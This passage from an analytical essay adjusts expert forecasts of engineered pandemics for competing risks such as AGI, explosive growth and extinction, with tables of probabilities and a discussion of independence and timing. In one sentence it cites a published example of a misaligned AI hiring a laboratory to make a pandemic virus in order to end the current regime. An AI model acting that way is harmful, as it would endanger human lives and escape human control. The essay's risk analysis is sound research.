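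The table applies both methods to the experts' 10.25%. The rows marked 2026 use the updated estimates of exit risk based on LEAP's forecasts. These estimates come from different people and start a few years later, so the results show only how sensitive the two methods are.

| Source of the exit estimate | Exit by 2100 | Pandemic chance by division | Pandemic chance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
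| 2026, explosive growth after AGI at the superforecasters' odds | 13% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | 30% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| 2026, explosive growth after AGI at 50% odds | 46% | 19% | 13.6% |
| Clancy's 2% a year | 79% | 49% | 20% |
| 2026, AGI itself | 82% | 57% | 21% |
| 2026, an impact at least as large as agriculture's | 91% | 114% | 26% |

Division gives a probability above 100% in the last row, so it can't be right in general. In the row for Clancy's 2%, about three fifths of the experts' 10.25% comes from worlds that have a pandemic and then leave the regime before 2100. Division treats all of the 10.25% as if it came from the few worlds that never leave.

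The formula also shows how a pandemic forecast should change when expectations about AI change. An expert who started with the tournament's figures might now put the chance of an exit by 2100 at 79% instead of 30%. If their view of the danger from pathogens has not changed, their forecast of an engineered pandemic should fall from 10.25% to 6.3%, because they now expect less time for one to happen first. A reader who saw only the lower forecast might wrongly conclude that biosecurity had improved, just as a flat cancer death rate once hid real progress against the disease.

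The corrected figure is also harder to interpret when exit rates are high. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, warn that imagining a world without the competing event is often impossible or scientifically uninformative. If an exit by 2100 is 91% likely, the 26% in the table applies to a century without an exit, which probably won't happen. The yearly hazard avoids this problem because it covers only years when the regime is still in place. A planner deciding what to spend on vaccines in the 2030s needs the yearly hazard more than a total for 2100.

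### Hazards that change over time

Neither hazard is likely to stay constant. The experts gave an 8% chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, so they expected most of the danger in the next few decades. If the exit rate stays at 0.46% a year, applying the formula to each period separately gives these yearly hazards:

| Period | Forecasts as given | By division | By the formula |
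|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0.38% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Total chance by 2100 | 10.25% | 14.6% | 11.4% |

Division gives about twice as high a hazard as the formula for the second half of the century. To get the conditional forecast for 2050, Clancy divides the experts' 8% by 88%, their chance that the regime lasts until then. In the forecast for 2100, Clancy divides the same 8% by 70%. This adds more than two percentage points, which are then counted as pandemic risk after 2050 although the experts expected those pandemics earlier. The error has little effect on the rest of the model, because Clancy uses the post-2050 rate only to help choose a rate for the time of perils.

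Accounting for timing lowers the total from 12.1% to 11.4%, a smaller change than replacing the division, which lowered it from 14.6% to 12.1%. Statisticians have found a similar pattern in drug trials. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises a comparison of methods for estimating the risk of 186 kinds of side effect in 17 trials. Methods that assumed constant hazards did well if they allowed for competing events such as death, but if they ignored competing events, their estimates were on average about twice as high as those of the best method. But half of the trials followed patients for less than about two and a half years. Over most of a century, timing can matter much more, especially if an exit is likely.

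AIRO's forecasts by AI models show one way the hazard of an exit might change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's September figures, the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 99.53% up to 2030, 94% up to 2050 and 87.7% up to 2100. Spreading the fall from 99.53% to 94% over twenty years gives a yearly hazard of 1 − (0.94/0.9953)^(1/20), or 0.29%. The same calculation gives about 0.11% a year from now until 2030 and 0.14% a year from 2050 to 2100, so the forecast hazard is highest in the 2030s and 2040s and then falls by about half.

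An early peak like this hides more of the late-century pandemic risk in an unconditional forecast, which counts a pandemic in 2070 only in the worlds still in the regime by then. A forecaster who expects many exits before 2050 will therefore give a 2070 pandemic a lower probability, however dangerous the pathogens of that decade would be.

Consider three forecasters who agree that there is a 10% chance of a pandemic between 2026 and 2100 and a 60% chance of an exit. They disagree only about when the exit would happen. If the pandemic hazard is constant, their forecasts imply very different dangers in a world without an exit:

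| When an exit could happen | Chance of a pandemic by 2100 if there is no exit |
|---|---|
| Only in the first 20 years | 21% |
| At any time, with a constant hazard | 15% |
| Only in the last 20 years | 11% |

Division would give 25% for all three, which would be right only if every exit happened immediately. The original 10% would need no correction if every exit happened on the last day of 2100. A planner who knows nothing about timing can therefore treat the original forecast as the lower limit and Clancy's result as the upper limit, as long as the two risks are independent and no pandemic follows an exit.

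AIRO's peak makes little difference because the total risk of an AI catastrophe is small. Averaged over 2050 to 2100, about 91% of worlds would not yet have had one, so a pandemic forecast for those decades needs raising by only about a tenth. The correction is much larger if AGI counts as an exit. LEAP's experts gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 80% by 2100, which leaves an average of 35% of worlds without AGI in the second half of the century.

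Correcting for exits at LEAP's dates raises the tournament experts' hazard for 2030–2050 from 0.35% to about 0.45% a year, and their hazard for 2050–2100 from 0.05% to about 0.15%. This affects an argument for faster science, because Clancy cites the forecast decline in pandemic risk after 2050 as evidence that science might eventually end the time of perils. The correction reduces that decline from a factor of seven to a factor of three. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from worlds leaving the regime rather than from better defences, though exits on this scale would not explain all of it. The experts of 2022 may also have expected AGI later than LEAP's panel does, in which case they attributed more of the decline to a real fall in danger.

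### Pandemics that delay AI

The calculations so far assume that a pandemic leaves the chance of a later exit unchanged. But a severe one could postpone advanced AI by killing researchers, disrupting the supply of computer chips or causing a depression that cuts investment. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to Open Philanthropy's essay contest, estimates a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic would delay transformative AGI beyond 2042, and another 5% for natural pandemics.

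For the engineered kind, they started from three published forecasts and converted each to a chance by about 2042:

- The 2008 conference survey gave a 10% chance of a billion deaths by 2100, which becomes 2.3%.
- About 30 participants in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% by 2050 for a pandemic killing at least 1% of humanity, which becomes about 2%.
- Toby Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe, about 3% in a century, becomes 0.6%. They multiplied this by ten, on the assumption that a pandemic bad enough to derail AI is ten times as likely as one that causes extinction.

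This gave a range of 2% to 6%. They considered halving this estimate, because AGI might arrive before the pandemic, and doubling it, because better AI and biotechnology would make engineered pandemics more likely. They settled on 5%. They left out any pandemic that AGI released, since that could not delay AGI's arrival.

The order of events matters here, as it does in the formula, because a pandemic that follows AGI cannot delay it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of that period, leaving nearly twenty years for something to derail it. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially. The 5% is therefore a useful example of the method but not a current forecast. It is also not independent evidence about pandemics, since the 3% figure came from Sanders's own team in the 2022 tournament.

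A delay matters less over a longer period. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended their estimate to 2100, they lowered the chance that pandemics of either kind would prevent AGI in time, from 10% to 5%, because the world would have decades to recover. A pandemic in 2040 that set AI back by five years would change whether AI arrives by 2100 only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last five years of the century.

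Delay would affect the corrected pandemic forecast most if any engineered pandemic prevented every exit until after 2100. All the exits in the forecast would then have to occur in worlds with no earlier pandemic, so the hazard of an exit in those worlds must be higher than the simple calculation assumes. The equations that Greene et al. use apply directly to this case, because each event rules out the other. Using them raises the experts' corrected forecast from 12.1% to 12.3% at the tournament's exit rate, and from about 20% to 22.5% at 2% a year. The real effect must be smaller, because no plausible pandemic would prevent AI, nuclear war and every other exit for the rest of the century.

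## Combining with biorisk when the risks share causes

The competing-risks formula assumes that exits and pandemics are independent. But a world war could lead to both, and AI could make pandemics more or less likely. How much this matters depends on which probability one wants to estimate.

If two events never happen together, the chance of at least one happening is the sum of their separate chances. If the less likely event only ever happens alongside the other, the chance of at least one is the larger of the two. Expert forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply a 30.1% chance of a non-biological exit by 2100 and give a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity. The chance of at least one of these is therefore between 30.1% and 34.1%, and it is 32.9% if they are independent. The range is never wider than the smaller of the two chances, so knowing nothing about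 shared causes adds at most four percentage points of uncertainty here.

Pandemic planners want the chance of a pandemic if the current regime lasts, and the limits on that chance are much further apart. The experts gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. The chance of one in a lasting regime would be zero if every such pandemic happened in a world that also left the regime by 2100, and 10.25/69.9, or 14.7%, if none did. Apart from rounding, Clancy's adjustment gives the second figure, the highest that the experts' forecasts allow.

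### Extinction by AI and explosive growth

Shared causes also affect the 30.1% itself, which is the sum of 5.1% for non-biological extinction and 25% for explosive growth. Adding them assumes that each rules out the other. Extinction certainly rules out later growth, but Clancy also assumes that "extinction is not possible if we obtain transformative AI", which is hard to defend. An AI that could wipe out humanity could probably transform the economy first, in which case the sum counts some worlds twice.

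The size of the error depends on how much the two events overlap:

| Assumption | Experts' chance of an exit by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Extinction and explosive growth never both happen | 30.1% |
| They are independent | 28.8% |
| All extinction by AI (3%) follows explosive growth | about 27% |

The last row may overstate the overlap, because an AI could kill everyone before it visibly affected world output. In the tournament's follow-up survey, experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI if growth had exceeded 15% by 2070, which suggests a smaller overlap. Taking 3% of the 25% gives an overlap of 0.75 percentage points and an exit chance of 29.4%, though different people supplied the two numbers.

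None of this changes the pandemic forecast much. Lowering the exit chance from 30.1% to 27% lowers the competing-risks formula's estimate for an engineered pandemic from 12.1% to 11.9%.

Double counting matters more for Clancy's upper estimate for the experts, 41.7%, which uses the chance of catastrophe instead of extinction. That estimate includes a 16.7% chance of a non-biological catastrophe, and AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. If all those AI catastrophes came after explosive growth, the upper estimate would fall to about 30%, close to the lower estimate.

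### Pandemics made with AI's help

Suppose a terrorist group makes a virus with a chatbot's advice. The mechanism is biological, but AI is part of the cause. Anyone correcting a pandemic forecast has to count the result as a pandemic, because the aim is to recover the whole risk of pandemics, and counting it as an exit caused by AI would leave it out. Someone deciding how strictly to regulate AI has good reason to count it as an exit caused by AI.

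The surveys also differ in how they classify catastrophes that involve both AI and biology. The tournament's question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would be "the cause of death", so a virus made with AI's help counts as biological there. Samotsvety would count it under both headings. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and experts interpreted that phrase differently. The median expert attributed about 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a smaller share rejected the idea that it is involved in every route to disaster, and considered the other routes substantial dangers on their own.

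In LEAP's median forecasts, the risk that remains after subtracting AI's share hardly rises if AI progress is rapid. It should have risen more if the experts thought AI would make pandemics much more likely and counted those pandemics under other causes. Most of the experts therefore probably either counted most AI-assisted pandemics under AI or expected few of them. Adding LEAP's forecast for AI to the tournament's forecast for pathogens could therefore count the same pandemics twice.

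The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* measured how far AI changes forecasts of biological risk. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They did this first without conditions and then under 13 scenarios for what language models could do. For some of these scenarios, they also considered safeguards.

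| Condition | Median expert's chance for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to carry out a demanding virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast was five times higher if AI matched the virologists, but that increase isn't an estimate of the effect of passing the test alone. People who learn that AI has passed it years early may also conclude that AI is advancing faster in general, and raise their estimates for that reason.

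Later evidence pointed the other way. In 2025, the company Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought the risk would be only twice as high if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold improvement. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, which months of debate had not achieved in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results better than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a modest reason to prefer their forecasts on this subject.

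The study's 0.3% is also hard to reconcile with the tournament. The tournament's experts implied a yearly chance of 0.18% before 2030 for an engineered pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, which is 800 times the death toll in the newer study. If both groups were right, more than half of all human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths would kill 80 million. More likely, the tournament's experts were far more worried than other specialists.

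### When AI raises or lowers biorisk

Clancy gives arguments in both directions. To support the case for danger, Clancy cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued in a 2014 book that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. AI tutors could make that research easier. Clancy is less sure how far they can replace the practical skill that scientists never write down.

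However, AI might also produce defences that end the threat. Clancy notes that leading AI companies work mostly outside the academic system that drives biology. Speeding up academic science could therefore bring dangerous viruses sooner without speeding up the AI-based defences. A pause would be more attractive if such defences are coming, since they might then arrive before the viruses do.

A simple example shows how each possibility affects a pandemic forecast. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that exits and pandemics are independent once its speed is known. The example ignores whether an exit or a pandemic comes first.

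| | Fast AI | Slow AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an exit | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of a pandemic, if AI adds to the danger | 16% | 4% | 10% |
| Chance of a pandemic, if AI brings defences | 4% | 16% | 10% |

Out of 100 worlds, 25 with fast AI and 45 with slow AI stay in the current regime. If AI adds to the danger, 5.8 of those 70 worlds (8.3%) have a pandemic. This is lower than the overall 10%, whereas Clancy's adjustment always raises the forecast. If AI brings defences, 8.2 of the 70 (11.7%) have a pandemic.

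The 8.3% is the right average for worlds in which the regime lasts, but AI is slow in most of them. A planner who sees AI advancing quickly should use 16%, even if no exit has happened yet.

Like AI in the dangerous case, war can both end the regime and make pandemics more likely. *Combination existential risks* (Brennan, 2019) discusses a nuclear war followed by a pandemic that further reduces the surviving population. It also gives the example of a misaligned AI that hires a laboratory to make a pandemic virus. In that example, the AI uses the pandemic to end the regime, so it makes little sense to ask which risk came first.

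### Biorisk after a transformation

Clancy assumes that no pandemic follows an exit. This is trivially true of extinction, but explosive growth makes up five sixths of the experts' 30.1%, and people could still catch diseases in a booming economy. The best argument for the assumption is that AI powerful enough to transform the economy could also detect outbreaks and produce vaccines very quickly. But growth above 15% in one year doesn't mean that anyone has built such defences, and the same growth could make laboratories cheaper and more common.

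Let r be the chance of a pandemic in worlds that leave the regime, divided by the chance in worlds that don't. Clancy sets r at zero. If the forecast is F and the chance of an exit is e, the chance of a pandemic in a lasting regime is

F / (1 − e + r × e)

The table applies this to the experts' 10.25%, again ignoring timing. The last column uses the 79% chance of an exit implied by Clancy's 2% a year.

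| Pandemic risk in worlds that exit | If the chance of an exit is 30.1% | If it is 79% |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 14.7% | 49% |
| Half as high (r = 0.5) | 12.1% | 17% |
| The same (r = 1) | 10.25% | 10.25% |
| Five times as high (r = 5) | 4.7% | 2.5% |

The fivefold row takes its ratio from the 2025 study, which concerned language models in the current regime, so it is a warning rather than a prediction. But it shows how much the answer depends on the assumption. At 79%, moving from r = 0 to r = 0.5 cuts the answer by almost two thirds. Someone who thinks an exit is likely therefore needs a view about pandemics after an exit before they can say anything useful about pandemics without an exit.

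### What the order of events cannot settle

Better forecasts of when each event will happen wouldn't show whether the two are independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for causes of death. Even if researchers know exactly how many people die of each cause at each age, some set of independent risks will always fit those figures perfectly, but so will infinitely many sets of linked risks, so a good fit is no evidence that the risks are independent.

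Suppose that out of 100 worlds, 10 have a pandemic first, 30 have an exit first, and 60 have neither by 2100. How many would have a pandemic by 2100 if exits were impossible?

- If none of the 30 would have gone on to have a pandemic, the chance of one is 10%.
- If all 30 would have, it is 40%.

The record of which event came first is the same in both cases. Assuming independence gives about 12%, near the bottom of the range. These limits differ from the earlier 0% and 14.7% because they apply to a world where an exit is impossible, rather than to worlds that happen to avoid one. The probability is the same for both kinds of world only if the risks are independent.

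Tsiatis's example shows how large the error can be. In it, people who would survive one disease for a long time tend to be those the other would kill early. With the stronger of the two links that Tsiatis tried, 67% of people would survive to age 4 (in arbitrary units) if only the first disease existed. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 30%, however much data they had. Tsiatis concluded that researchers need to study how the diseases themselves interact.

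The surveys give medians for only two or three dates, which is much less information than Tsiatis allowed for. The 12.1% from the competing-risks formula is therefore what the experts' answers imply *if* the risks are independent, and the answers cannot confirm that they are.

There are ways round the problem. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which data on other characteristics of each case overturn the theorem. A person's age or smoking habits, for instance, might shift the risk of one disease more than the other. Survey researchers have an easier option, because they can simply ask forecasters what they believe about the connection. Four questions would help:

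1. What is the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2050 if the current regime lasts until then?
2. How does that answer change if AI progress is slow or rapid?
3. What is the chance of such a pandemic in the twenty years after a transformation?
4. How would such a pandemic change the chance of a later exit?

The first question would give planners their number without a formula. The second would show whether forecasters see AI as a shared cause, and the third would replace Clancy's zero. All four questions would need to specify that a pandemic created with AI's help counts as a pandemic.

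LEAP uses slow and rapid scenarios, but wave 9 didn't separate pandemics from other catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO does forecast biorisk separately and includes conditional forecasts, though AI forecasters have been weakest at the conditional ones.

### The value of removing one risk

Shared causes also affect how much safer the world would be without engineered pandemics. Removing one risk lowers the total by its full size only if it never coincides with another. Toby Ord discusses how risks combine in chapter 6 of *The Precipice*. *A critique of The Precipice* praises the mathematics of that discussion, though it criticises other parts of the chapter.

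The tournament's experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from all causes by 2100, including 4% for engineered pathogens. Their answers allow three simple cases:

| Relation between engineered pandemics and other catastrophes | Total risk without engineered pandemics | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same century | 16% | 4 points |
| Independent | 16.7% | 3.3 points |
| Engineered pandemics only in centuries with another catastrophe | 20% | None |

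In the last case, preventing pandemics could still save a great many lives, but every century with a pandemic would have a catastrophe anyway. The best investment might then be to reduce a shared cause, such as war between great powers, because that would lower both risks.

Even independent risks combine in ways that people find unintuitive. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that raising the chance of surviving one threat from 4% to 9% does more good than raising the chance of surviving a second, independent threat from 40% to 80%. The chance of surviving both is the product of the separate chances, so the first change raises it to 3.6% (9% × 40%) and the second to only 3.2% (4% × 80%). In their experiments, people dividing an imaginary $100 million among three threats spread the money too evenly and gave too little to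 the threats that humanity was least likely to survive.

By the same logic, a high risk from other causes makes preventing pandemics less valuable. If the other risks came to 79%, removing an independent 4% risk would lower the total by only 0.8 points. Clancy's 79% chance of an exit shouldn't be used this way, though, because most of it comes from transformative AI, which might turn out well. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a related caveat from Ord. Some risks, including AI, may be more likely in worlds with an unusually good future, so their share of the total risk understates how much would be lost. A pandemic shortly before a beneficial transformation could likewise do far more harm than one shortly before a nuclear war.

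### Which uncertainties matter most

The table ranks four uncertainties by how far each moves the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 in a world without an exit. The rows start from the tournament experts' 10.25%, with two exceptions. The lower figure for the choice of panel comes from superforecasters, and the row on dependence uses the example with fast and slow AI.

| Uncertainty | Range | Gap |
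|---|---|---|
| What counts as a transformation | 11% to 21% | 10 points |
| Which panel to trust | 4.1% to 12.1% | 8 points |
| When exits happen | 10.25% to 14.7% | 4 points |
| Whether the risks share causes | 8.3% to 11.7% | 3 points |

The definition of transformation has an even larger effect on the chance of an exit itself. That chance is 13% if explosive growth rarely follows AGI and 82% if AGI alone counts as transformation. It is 3.65% or 30.1% depending on which of the tournament's two groups is used, while double counting extinction by AI changes the experts' figure by only three percentage points. For the pandemic forecast, however, the choice of panel matters most in relative terms, because it changes the answer threefold while the definition changes it only twofold.

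Dependence's place in the ranking is the least certain. It comes last because the example assumes a moderate link and ignores what happens after an exit. If pandemics were five times as likely in worlds that exit, the experts' forecast for a lasting regime would fall to 4.7%, and dependence would matter about as much as the definition of transformation.
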